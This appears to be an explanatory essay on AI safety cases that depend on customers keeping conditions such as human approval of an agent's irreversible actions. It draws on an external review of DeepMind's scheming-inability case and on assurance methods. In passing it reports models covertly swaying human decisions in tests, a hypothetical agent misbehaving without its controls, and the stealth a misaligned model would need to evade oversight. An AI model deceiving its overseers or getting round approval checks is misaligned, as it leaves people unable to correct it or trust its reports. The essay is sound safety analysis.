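Six reviewers spent roughly four person-months in total examining Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one that RobotCorp's staff tried to reuse. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), they report that they could not establish what deployment the safety case covered, even though it was unusually explicit about its argument compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model.

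The main claim is that a model, "X", in a deployment, "Y", could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. For "Y", Google DeepMind specified only "internal deployment". The reviewers could not tell whether this meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. They also did not learn which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or under what oversight. The difference could be large, since a mistake in an Android update would reach far more people than one in a research team's code.

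Google DeepMind's safety case assumes compliance by the deployer, here Google's own teams, although it argues from what the model can't do and so should need little from the deployer. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and that the model would face oversight at least as strong. A misaligned model would therefore need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. If Google's teams watch the model less closely than they watch each other, less stealth might be enough.

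Barrett and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt this assumption. The case did not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down. Ordinary oversight has also failed to stop severe losses that involved no stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In Google DeepMind's own tests, the models swayed human decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. This result is also relevant to A2, because the person approving the agent's actions will often rely on the agent's own account of why an action is necessary.

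The reviewers also asked how long the case would last. Google DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this to a measurable limit. During that time, its engineers would be working to improve planning and the understanding of other people's thoughts, which make a model more useful but also better at deception. Barrett and colleagues therefore called for a sub-argument stating what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. For the agent, the developer might write that the claim lapses for any customer whose logs show a script approving deletions.

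The review is good evidence of what Google DeepMind published but weaker evidence of what it knew, because the company may have had internal documents that answered some of these questions. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to make a deployment decision or published it as research. They applied the stricter standard suited to a deployment decision, and they regard the gaps as typical of the field.

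Their recommendations would bring AI closer to the car and railway procedures. They want developers to specify which groups can access a system, what tasks it performs, how much autonomy it has, which tools and networks it can reach, who oversees it, and how far it is isolated from other systems. This list overlaps heavily with the conditions of use described earlier. A customer could compare it with its own deployment line by line, as a carmaker does with a safety manual.

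### When nobody keeps the condition

A conditional claim can be true but useless. If none of the 40 customers approves anything, the claim that the agent would be acceptably safe with approval may still be true, but all 40 would be running the agent without a safety argument.

The developer can also make its claim easier to defend by adding conditions, though each one may reduce the number of customers the claim covers. If there were five conditions and each customer had a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, the claim would cover about 59% of customers (0.9⁵), or roughly 24 of the 40. The strictest conditions are the most tempting to include. Requiring a person to approve every action would make the safety argument very easy to make, but it would also remove most of the reason for buying an agent, and busy customers would probably stop complying.

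A defender can reply that a narrow true claim is still better than a broad false one. A customer that reads A2 and knows it has no approvers can see that the developer's argument doesn't apply to it. An unconditional claim would have misled it. The defender can also point out that the car and railway industries never relied on the conditional claim alone. An integrator has to confirm each condition first, so the objection only applies to people who rely on the claim without doing so.

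Both replies are sound, but the second relies on someone competent checking the condition, which an AI developer can't take for granted. A carmaker employs safety engineers to read the manual, whereas the agent's customer might be a sales department that accepted the terms without reading them. Like Graydon's two reviewers, the developer and the customer may each assume that the other has checked.

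The developer's board faces a further difficulty because its decision to release the agent is unconditional. The agent will go to 40 companies, including any that ignore A2, and the board needs to know whether it will be safe enough there. The claim "if a person approves every irreversible action, the agent is acceptably safe" answers only part of that question. The board could wait for each customer to confirm the condition, as a railway would, or estimate how many will keep it. If it releases the agent without doing either, it is acting as though A2 were true.

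### Safety cases as paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful one would have exposed the dangers behind the fire. He found that the people who produced the actual safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

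Conditional claims are especially easy to reduce to a formality. A writer who finds a hazard hard to address can add an assumption that someone else controls it, which completes the document and makes it look more careful than before.

Feakins and colleagues fear that frontier AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision. They contrast cases written only for release with aviation, where engineers reduce the chance of harm through decisions made throughout an aircraft's design, and test flights are only part of the evidence that it is safe to fly. They also find basic mistakes in how AI researchers use safety cases. One published example places evidence directly beneath a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

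Feakins and colleagues suggest that a more capable system is more likely to need a safe organisation around it. They are criticising Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, who implied that arguments about an organisation's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. If Feakins and colleagues are right, safety arguments will depend more on conditions on deployers as models improve, and a one-sentence assumption will be less adequate.

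Feakins and colleagues would still keep safety cases. They note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal to replace them with "risk cases". They propose basing the safety case on continuous risk management. The developer would keep a log of hazards, record what it did about each, and name a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For A2, the developer would log the hazard that the agent destroys a customer's records. A named person would have to accept or refuse the risk that customers skip approval, which would give that person a reason to ask what customers actually do.

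Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that few empirical studies test whether safety cases work and that such evidence is hard to produce, though most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Practitioners' opinions are some evidence, but they can be wrong. The Nimrod's engineers also thought well of their aircraft before one caught fire in flight and crashed in 2006.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone arguing that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so and may not notice reasons against. She recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

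Assumptions about other people's conduct are very susceptible to this bias. A developer that wants to release its agent will remember 40 signed contracts and several reassuring calls with customers, but it is unlikely to think of a customer's script that approves deletions at 3 a.m.

Defenders of safety cases reply that someone else can search for faults. Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not safe to deploy as Google DeepMind proposed. Each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it, so that early opinions would not influence the others. They then wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against the original, one each on its reliance on tests, its reliance on human oversight, and its neglect of how the organisation itself manages safety. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has similarly reviewed Anthropic's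 reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. Such reviews are easier when the argument is explicit, because critics can see which premise to attack.

The Gemini review took four person-months and consisted of a single round of criticism, with one response from the reviewers and no revised case from the developer. The reviewers worked mainly from published documents, so they could show that the oversight assumption lacked support but not whether it was true. For cases that depend on human approval, Barrett and colleagues want developers to give reviewers example failures, near-misses and evidence that people applied the controls in that setting. For A2, that evidence would have to come from the 40 customers.

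## The view that compliance must be shown or enforced

If the 40 customers can't supply that evidence, some safety engineers would conclude that the developer should not assume A2. They think any assumption that the safety claim depends on should become a claim backed by its own evidence. If the developer can't find that evidence, they think it should change the agent, or how customers use it, until the safety claim no longer depends on the assumption.

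A2 matters by this test. The developer probably also assumes that its customers' computer clocks are roughly right, but that assumption matters very little, because a wrong clock makes a log harder to read without deleting any records.

The main reason for this view is that an assumption can be the weakest part of an argument and still get the least work. The developer could strengthen G2, the claim that the agent behaves acceptably with human approval switched on, by running another thousand tests under that condition. But those tests would not make a customer's staff any more likely to read a request before approving it.

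### A separate argument for confidence

In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, proposed writing two linked arguments. The safety argument covers how the design deals with each hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument, and assurance claim points connect the two. They thought that mixing the two arguments produced long, rambling documents in which weak points were easy to miss.

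Their central idea is the "assurance deficit", a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in some part of the argument. Their method would require the developer to persuade a sceptical reader that there are grounds for believing A2, that it has identified the remaining deficits, and that these are too small to cause concern. For each deficit, the developer has to argue that significant evidence against A2 is unlikely to exist, that the safety argument is not very sensitive to the gap, or both.

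A deficit is a gap in the evidence that nobody has investigated, so the missing evidence could support or contradict the claim. Hawkins and colleagues suggest asking how likely a search would be to find evidence against the claim. In the agent's case, nobody has checked who approves deletions at night. If the developer suspects that a search would find scripts approving them, it can't dismiss the gap as harmless.

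They list four ways to deal with a deficit, all of which are open to the developer:

- It can change the system's design, for example by making its gateway hold every irreversible action until an approval arrives.
- It can change how customers use the system, for example by offering a read-only agent to those who have nobody to approve actions.
- It can change the safety argument, for example by adding separate evidence that the agent rarely attempts a harmful deletion.
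- It can collect more evidence for the confidence argument, for example by inspecting the approval step at customers' offices.

They do not expect anyone to close every gap, since an author could collect evidence forever. The effort should reflect the risk, which depends on how likely the assertion is to be false and how much damage that would do to the argument. In a large safety case, they would start with the parts that contribute most to reducing risk. For an agent that can destroy a company's records, A2 would be among the first.

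### Patients who might alter an insulin pump

The safety argument for the hypothetical insulin pump that illustrated assurance claim points also depends on the assumption that patients will not alter the device. The argument relies on the design document, which would no longer describe an altered pump. Hawkins and colleagues give two reasons for accepting the doubt about tampering, and Graydon reproduces them. Patients are "generally considered responsible" and nobody has reported any tampering. The pump also checks its own operation for consistency, which would very probably reveal tampering and raise an alarm.

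The lack of reports is weak evidence because there might be none even if patients were altering their pumps. A patient who did so might not want to admit it, and the manufacturer might never have asked. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, argue that good evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure of this, which they take from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

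(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence and close to 0 for weak evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim is "no patient has altered a pump" and the evidence is that the manufacturer has received no reports. The absence of reports is certain if the claim is true and 90% likely if it is false, because few patients would mention an alteration. The measure is then (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9), or about 0.05. Now suppose that altered pumps detect the change and notify the manufacturer, so that the chance of receiving no reports when the claim is false falls to 5%. The measure rises to about 0.90, because an altered pump would probably have produced a report.

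The checks are also the better reason because they do not depend on what patients are like, so they still work if the pump becomes popular with people who like to take devices apart. Engineers can test the checks by altering some pumps and counting the alarms, whereas it is hard to think of a test for whether patients in general are responsible.

Someone who can alter a pump may also be able to disable its checks, and an alarm helps only if someone responds to it. The pump is hypothetical, so "very probably" is not based on a measured detection rate, which a real manufacturer would need.

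When Graydon redrew the argument, he instead defined "insulin pump" as the device described in the design document "as shipped to wholesalers". This clearly and honestly excludes pumps that patients later alter, but it doesn't protect those patients.

A developer could easily defend A2 with the weaker reason that its customers are reputable companies and none has reported skipping an approval. The equivalent of the pump's checks would be a gateway that blocks any irreversible action submitted without an approval.

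### Leaving no credible doubt

Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, set a high standard for accepting a safety case in their method, Assurance 2.0. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that the argument must be "indefeasible", meaning that the people making it have considered all credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Doubts may remain only if they know about them and have decided that they do not matter.

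Assurance 2.0 also requires deductive reasoning, so that if the claims below a conclusion are true, the conclusion must be true. The agent's argument fails this requirement without A2. The agent could behave acceptably with restricted network access and human approval (G2), and be able to reach only approved sites (G3), but still be unsafe at a company where nobody approves anything. Assurance 2.0 fills this kind of gap with a "side-claim", which has the same logical force as the other claims. A2 would be a side-claim, so the conclusion would depend on it as much as on the test results. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking such a gap in an unfinished case with a side-claim that amounts to "something missing here", as a reminder that nobody has supported it yet.

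The method lets an author leave a side-claim as an explicit assumption, and the argument will still have a valid form. But the argument is sound only if its premises are also true and reviewers have indefeasible confidence in them. So the developer could write A2 in an assumption box but would still have to persuade reviewers that no credible doubt about it could change the decision to release the agent.

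Objections take effect more automatically than in GSN. If someone attaches a doubt to A2, even without an argument, A2 becomes "unsupported" until somebody answers the doubt. Every conclusion that needs A2 also becomes unsupported, including G1, the claim that the agent is acceptably safe. G1 does not become false, because the agent might be safe for some other reason.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow the developer to accept the doubt about A2 only if the risk, which combines the likelihood of being wrong with the worst consequences, is below a threshold for concern. The developer could accept a doubt about whether anyone approves the deletion of temporary files, but would have to eliminate or mitigate the same doubt about a customer's financial records. Small doubts can also add up, so a hundred of one kind might be unacceptable even if ten would be acceptable.

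Critics can fairly object that the standard is too demanding for this use. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly had conventional systems in mind, such as aircraft controls and nuclear plants, and they expect near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands a large language model that well, let alone the staff at 40 companies.

Experience with the method in frontier AI is limited and mixed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025) tried it on an argument that a model lacked the ability to help with cyberattacks. They found that it was difficult to put credible numbers on their confidence, but that trying to do so could improve the safety case. In the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case, two of the reviewers weighed evidence with measures like the one above. Barrett and colleagues report that this made the two reviewers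 examine the evidence from different angles, but that the results were not directly useful.

Requiring evidence for A2 also raises the problem of where to stop, because the evidence needs a reason to trust it, and so does that reason. Practitioners who took part in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) described this as a barrier to assessing confidence, along with a lack of guidance and the difficulty of reassessing an argument after it changes. Bloomfield and Rushby propose stopping when no remaining doubt could change the decision. This rule is sensible, but somebody has to judge when the developer has reached that point, and a developer eager to release its agent will tend to think so too early. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, expects better processes to help more than new notations or tools, and his method includes looking for ways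 the system may be unsafe.

### Evidence that customers approve actions

A developer that accepts this view must decide what counts as evidence for A2. The table lists five kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | How it can lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed terms | The customer promised to have a person approve irreversible actions | Whether anyone set up the approval step | The staff who knew about the promise leave |
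| Self-attestation | Someone at the customer stated that approval happens | Whatever that person doesn't know or would rather not report | The approval step changes after the statement |
| Independent audit | An outsider found approval working in the cases examined | Teams, hours and actions outside the sample | The customer changes its software or staff after the audit |
| Logs | An approval came before each recorded action | Whether the approver was a person who looked, and anything the logs don't cover | Logging breaks, or the customer negotiates zero data retention |
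| Technical restriction | The system blocks irreversible actions that have no approval | Whether the approver looked, and actions taken by another route | A setting changes, or someone finds a way round the block |

Signed terms do little to distinguish customers that comply from those that don't, because all 40 signed. Bloomfield and Rushby would describe the signature as evidence for "something measured" (that the company signed), when the developer needs evidence for "something useful" (that a person checks each action). To infer the second from the first, the developer needs a reason to think that companies that sign such terms also keep them. The contract is still worth having, since it sets out what the customer must do and can give the developer grounds for suspending access.

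Self-attestation is slightly better if it is specific. A customer with no approvers can easily sign a general statement, but would find it harder to name the people on duty each night. Attestation still adds little to a contract, because a company that has promised approval will usually also say it is providing it. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence helps most when it would be surprising given only the first piece, but not surprising if the claim were true. An auditor's unannounced visit is more likely to produce such evidence than another signed form.

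An auditor can also test whether approvers pay attention. With the customer's permission, the auditor could send a harmless request that any careful reader would refuse, such as one to delete a dummy folder labelled "do not delete". The result goes out of date when the customer changes its approval step. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem in software testing, where engineers had used a previous version of the system to validate their method of judging test results. The requirements had since changed a little, and without more information about the changes they considered the earlier validation of no value.

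Logs can cover every hour of the year, which an audit can't, but they record only that an approval was given, not whether the approver thought about it. It is therefore debatable which should rank higher. A developer would do best to have both, using the audit to find out whether approvers look at what they approve and the logs to check that approvals continue afterwards.

The developer also needs to ask which customers the logs come from, because under A3 some customers keep theirs private. Good logs from the other customers do not show what happens at these companies, which may handle approvals quite differently. Abraham Wald noticed a similar gap during the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked its statisticians where to add armour to its planes. The returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines. Wald pointed out that the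 engines needed the armour, because the figures left out the planes that had not come back, including those with heavy engine damage.

A technical restriction ranks highest because it stops an unapproved action instead of reporting one. It still can't prove all of A2, because a script can send an approval as easily as a person can. The developer could make this harder by requiring approvers to sign in with a physical security key and type the name of whatever the agent is about to delete, but a tired employee may do both without thinking. The developer therefore still has to make a smaller assumption, that whoever approves an action has considered it.

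All five kinds of evidence can become outdated once the agent is in use. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, observe that much of the guidance on safety cases focuses on writing them at design time. A developer following that guidance might collect strong evidence for A2 before release and never update it.

### Designing for customers who don't comply

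Some people go further and argue that safety should not depend on compliance at all. A drug company prints a maximum dose on the label, but it may also fit a child-resistant cap because it can foresee that some parents will leave the bottle within reach. A developer with 40 customers can likewise foresee that someone will skip an approval when they are busy.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of high-risk AI systems to evaluate the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use in the developer's instructions, so skipping a required approval could count as this kind of misuse.

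The developer could limit the harm from skipped approvals by making the agent's deletions recoverable for 30 days, so that a customer that noticed in time could restore its records. Nobody can reliably take back a payment or an email to a journalist, so for actions like these the developer could have its own gateway hold each request until an approved user confirms it. The developer could also remove the agent's ability to make payments.

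The developer could also test the agent with the condition broken. The agent misbehaved in tests that left out both the network limits and the approval, so those tests don't show what it would do if only the approval were missing. To find out, the developer could run the agent under a deadline, behind the gateway, with a script that approves everything. If harmful actions were rare enough, the safety claim could stand without A2, and human approval would be an extra protection. If they were common, the developer would at least know how much it was relying on A2. In Hawkins and colleagues' terms, this measures how sensitive the argument is to the deficit.

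These measures appeal to developers partly because developers can implement most of them before release, without involving customers. But a gateway that holds actions for approval will slow down every customer, including those whose approvers are careful. The developer also has to run an approval service at all hours, and an agent that can't make payments is less useful to a customer that wants it to pay invoices.

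Some conditions are also much easier to enforce than others. Of the six kinds described earlier, software can do a good deal to control users, tools, configuration and logging. Permitted purpose is harder to enforce this way, because a letter written for a forbidden purpose may look exactly like one written for a permitted purpose. Human oversight is easier to enforce than permitted purpose but harder than the other four.

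### What a technical restriction assumes

Opponents of the stricter view reply that a technical restriction replaces one assumption with several others. The developer's own gateway enforces A1, but the claim that the agent reaches only approved sites also depends on the list of sites being correct, the agent having no other network connection, and no approved site passing its requests on to an unapproved one. A customer's engineer, trying to fix a fault, could break the second condition by giving the agent another connection.

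A central control can also fail everywhere at once. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues cite it as a case in which ordinary controls failed to prevent severe harm. If the developer puts a bad setting into its gateway, all 40 customers could be exposed the same day, whereas a customer that stops approving actions exposes only itself.

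This reply is a strong one, but it doesn't show that contracts are as reliable as technical restrictions. The developer can test its own gateway for each of these failures and fix any it finds for everyone at once, but it can't do the same for 40 approval steps in 40 companies' software.

The reply is much stronger for models whose weights customers can download. Anyone who has the weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, can run the model on their own computers, so the agent's traffic no longer has to pass through the developer's gateway. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, but someone with the weights and enough skill can undo that training. The developer also can't recall existing copies or force anyone to install a corrected version. It still has its licence, but that is the weakest kind of evidence in the table.

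A supporter of the stricter view would accept this and conclude that the developer should release the weights only after showing that the model is acceptably safe even if users break every condition in the licence. Otherwise, the developer should keep the model on its own servers. Opponents can answer that this would prevent releases whose benefits outweigh the harm from a few users who break the terms. To settle the disagreement, the two sides would need to estimate how many users break the terms and how much harm they cause.

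### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act would give some conditions of use the force of law. Its term for the developer is usually "provider". The relevant articles cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and education, and some safety components in products. An agent that filters job applications would normally be high-risk, but one that tidies a company's files normally would not.

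Suppose the developer sells a recruitment version of its agent. Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions for use, much like the safety manual for a car component. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its limitations, the human oversight it needs and, where relevant, how to collect its logs. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, in which the system may create risks. The developer would therefore have to give A2 to the customer as an instruction, such as "assign a person to approve each rejection".

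Article 26 requires the customer to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The customer must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

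A legal duty gives a customer a better reason to comply than a contract does, because the developer may be reluctant to enforce a contract against a paying customer. The duty is a reason to expect compliance, but it is not evidence that the customer has complied. Article 26 requires customers to keep logs but not to send them to the developer routinely, so the rule helps investigators more than developers. Customers with zero data retention could follow the article and still leave the developer unable to check A2.

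Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A customer that bought the ordinary file-tidying agent and set it to filter job applications could become responsible for risk management, technical documentation and the assessment required before use. The original developer would have to cooperate and provide information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the agent into a high-risk system. This exception gives developers a legal reason to write their exclusions clearly. But Article 25 only moves responsibility to the customer, and the agent would be filtering applications without a safety case until the customer wrote one.

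These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A developer writing a safety case for its recruitment agent today could cite Article 26 only as a future duty for its customers.

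## The view that doubt about compliance should be given a number

A contract, an audit or a legal duty makes a customer more likely to approve an agent's irreversible actions. But the developer's board can't learn from any of these how likely the customer is to do so, or how much more dangerous the agent becomes if the customer skips this step. Some safety researchers think a safety case should express both as probabilities and use them in reaching its conclusion.

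British engineers ran into this problem in the early 1990s, while regulators were deciding whether to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The reactor's emergency shutdown software was supposed to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. According to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough for this. A review of the whole plant then found that a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim, so the software needed to achieve only one failure in 1,000. The regulators accepted that figure, and later tests supported it. But it was never clear how confident the regulators had been at the time, or what they should have done about the remaining doubt.

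### Assumption doubt

Assumption doubt is the probability that an assumption underlying an argument is false. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, separate uncertainty about how a system will behave from uncertainty about the assessment of it. An engineer might estimate that a pump fails once in 1,000 uses but be only 90% sure of that estimate. *Confidence* argues that confidence in a claim depends on the strength of the evidence, the correctness of the reasoning and the truth of the assumptions. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, conjectures that doubt about assumptions is harder to handle than weak evidence.

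One reason is that an engineer can usually strengthen weak evidence by collecting more of it. If software handles 4,602 demands without failing, a statistician can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and further successes increase that confidence. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the "oracle", the means of judging whether each output was correct, makes no mistakes. If the oracle passes every output, more tests add no evidence that the software is reliable.

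This puts a cap on what an argument can achieve. Let C be a claim and A an assumption behind it. Then

P(C) = P(C | A) P(A) + P(C | not A) P(not A)

Here P(C | A) is the probability that the claim is true if the assumption is true. The developer can bring P(C | A) close to 1 by testing the agent with human approval switched on, but those tests don't affect P(C | not A). If the developer has no grounds for thinking the agent safe without approval, its argument supports a confidence of at most P(A). A developer that is 98% sure of A2 therefore can't justify more than 98% confidence in the claim, however many tests it runs.

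Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied this effect in a model of software supported by tests judged by an oracle and by a formal check that the program met its specification. As the software passed more tests, doubt about it fell and then levelled off above zero, because the oracle and the specification might both be wrong.

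The result also depended heavily on whether the two doubts were correlated. In one example, there was a 20% chance that the specification was wrong. The remaining doubt about the software was 0.00022 if the oracle was right in all of those cases, and 0.098, more than 400 times as large, if it was wrong in all of them. A1 and A2 could easily fail together in the same way. An engineer who gives the agent a second network connection to get a job finished may also write a script to approve its deletions. A developer that estimates the two doubts separately and multiplies them will then underestimate the chance that both assumptions fail.

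Littlewood and Wright even found cases where successful tests reduced confidence in the software. With one set of starting beliefs, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run of successes suggested that the oracle was broken. They found these cases by numerical search and take no position on whether real experts would hold such beliefs. Still, the same reasoning applies to approvals. If a customer's log shows 10,000 requests and no refusals, the agent may be asking only for sensible things, or nobody may be reading the requests.

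### The risk at one customer

The developer can use the same formula to calculate a risk. Let "harm" mean that the agent destroys a customer's records beyond recovery at some point in a year. Either A2 is true of that customer for the year or it isn't, so the chance of harm is the chance of harm with A2 true plus the chance of harm with A2 false:

P(harm) = P(harm and A2) + P(harm and not A2)

Each term is the probability of the situation multiplied by the probability of harm in that situation, which gives

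P(harm) = P(harm | A2) P(A2) + P(harm | not A2) P(not A2)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of harm is 0.0001 at a customer that approves every irreversible action and 0.05 at one that doesn't. Suppose also that the developer is 98% sure that this customer complies. Then

P(harm) = 0.0001 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.000098 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

This is about eleven times the 0.0001 in a purely conditional claim. About 91% of the risk comes from the 2% chance that the customer doesn't comply. The table shows what happens if the developer improves one input at a time.

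| Change | Harm with approval | Harm without approval | Chance of compliance | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.0011 |
| The agent behaves ten times better with approval | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.0010 |
| The chance of a breach halves | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0006 |
| Harm without approval becomes ten times rarer | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.0002 |

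Making the agent ten times safer under supervision hardly reduces the risk, although much of a developer's testing might aim at that. Even if supervised harm were impossible, the overall risk would still be 0.001. The chance of a breach would have to fall to about 0.2% before non-compliance contributed no more risk than compliance.

### A more conservative bound

The calculation above needs a figure for harm without approval, and the developer has no good basis for one unless it has tested the agent with the approval condition broken and all the others met.

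Bishop and colleagues derived a bound that does without this figure. An expert states only one belief, that with confidence 1 − x the system's probability of failure on each demand is at most y. Many different sets of beliefs are consistent with that statement, and the researchers looked for the most pessimistic one. In it, the failure probability is exactly y in the cases where the expert is right, and 1 in the cases where the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand is then at most

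(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For the agent, one customer's year of use can count as one demand. The developer is 98% confident that the yearly chance of harm is at most 0.0001, so x is 0.02 and y is 0.0001. The bound is 0.02 + 0.0001 − 0.000002, or about 0.0201, roughly 18 times the earlier result of 0.0011.

The bound is harsher because it assumes that harm is certain whenever the developer's belief is wrong, whereas the earlier calculation put the chance of harm without approval at 5%. The developer should use the 5% figure if it can defend it; otherwise, a reviewer can reasonably ask for a figure nearer the bound.

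Very few experts could meet such a standard. An expert who argues for one failure in 10,000 must be 99.91% confident of that figure before one in 1,000 can be treated as a safe upper limit. Bloomfield and colleagues call this kind of reasoning "unforgiving". They doubt that real experts would ever express the 99.999% confidence needed for a limit of one in 100,000, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

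Small doubts can largely determine an average even without the worst-case assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge how often a safety system would fail when needed. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The researchers report that the group was about 90% confident of a failure probability below 0.01, but that the average was still 0.01.

The bound falls as a system builds up a record of success. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99% confident of a failure probability below 0.0005. The bound starts at about 0.0105 and drops to 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure. More successes bring it closer to 0.0005 but never below, because the expert expressed no belief about lower values.

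This is of limited help to the developer, because fifty demands would take 50 years of use at one customer. A single year without harm is also poor evidence of compliance, since a customer in breach has a 95% chance of having one. It lowers the probability that the customer was in breach only from 2% to about 1.9%.

### Forty customers

A2 covers all 40 customers. If each complies with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that they all comply is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45. A2 as written is therefore more likely to be false than true, even though the developer has good reason to trust any particular customer.

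Under the same assumptions, the chance of harm at one or more of the 40 customers in a year is about 4.3%, compared with 0.4% if all of them complied. A board that saw only the figure for a single customer might approve a release that it would question if it saw the combined figure.

Independence is doubtful, though. Suppose 30 of the customers hired the same integrator, a firm that installs the agent and connects it to their software. There is a 2% chance that the integrator leaves the approval step set to "approve automatically" and the 30 customers never change it. The other 10 set up their own systems independently, each with a 2% chance of a breach. The chance that everyone complies rises to 0.98¹¹, or about 0.80, but there is now a 2% chance that 30 customers are in breach at once, which would be practically impossible if they were independent. With those 30 in breach, the chance of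 harm at one or more of them within the year would be about 79%.

The average number of customers in breach is 0.8 in both versions, but linking them concentrates the breaches into rare years in which many customers are in breach. A default setting in the developer's own installation guide could link all 40 customers in this way. So could a mistake in the 98% estimate, since a developer that is too optimistic about one customer is probably too optimistic about the rest.

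Suppose each of 40 customers has a 2% chance of being in breach. Even if the developer knows nothing about how the customers are linked, it can put the chance of full compliance between 0.20 and 0.98. The chance is lowest if no two customers are ever in breach at the same time, because the 2% chances then add up to 80%. It is highest if the customers always comply or fail together. To narrow this range, the developer could ask each customer who installed the agent and which settings they changed.

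### What 40 clean audits show

The developer might hope to replace its guess of 98% with data. Suppose an auditor visits each of its 40 customers once, on a random day, and finds no breaches. If the audits were thorough, the developer knows that each customer complied on the day it was visited. To judge the other days, it needs to estimate the breach rate, the chance that a customer is in breach on a random day.

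If the breach rate is p and the audits are independent, the chance of 40 clean audits is (1 − p)⁴⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

After 40 audits that found no breaches, the developer still can't rule out a breach rate of about 7%. At that rate, the yearly chance of harm at one customer would be about 0.0037, 37 times the figure for a customer that always approves actions. The 7% bound would be higher if auditors sometimes missed a breach.

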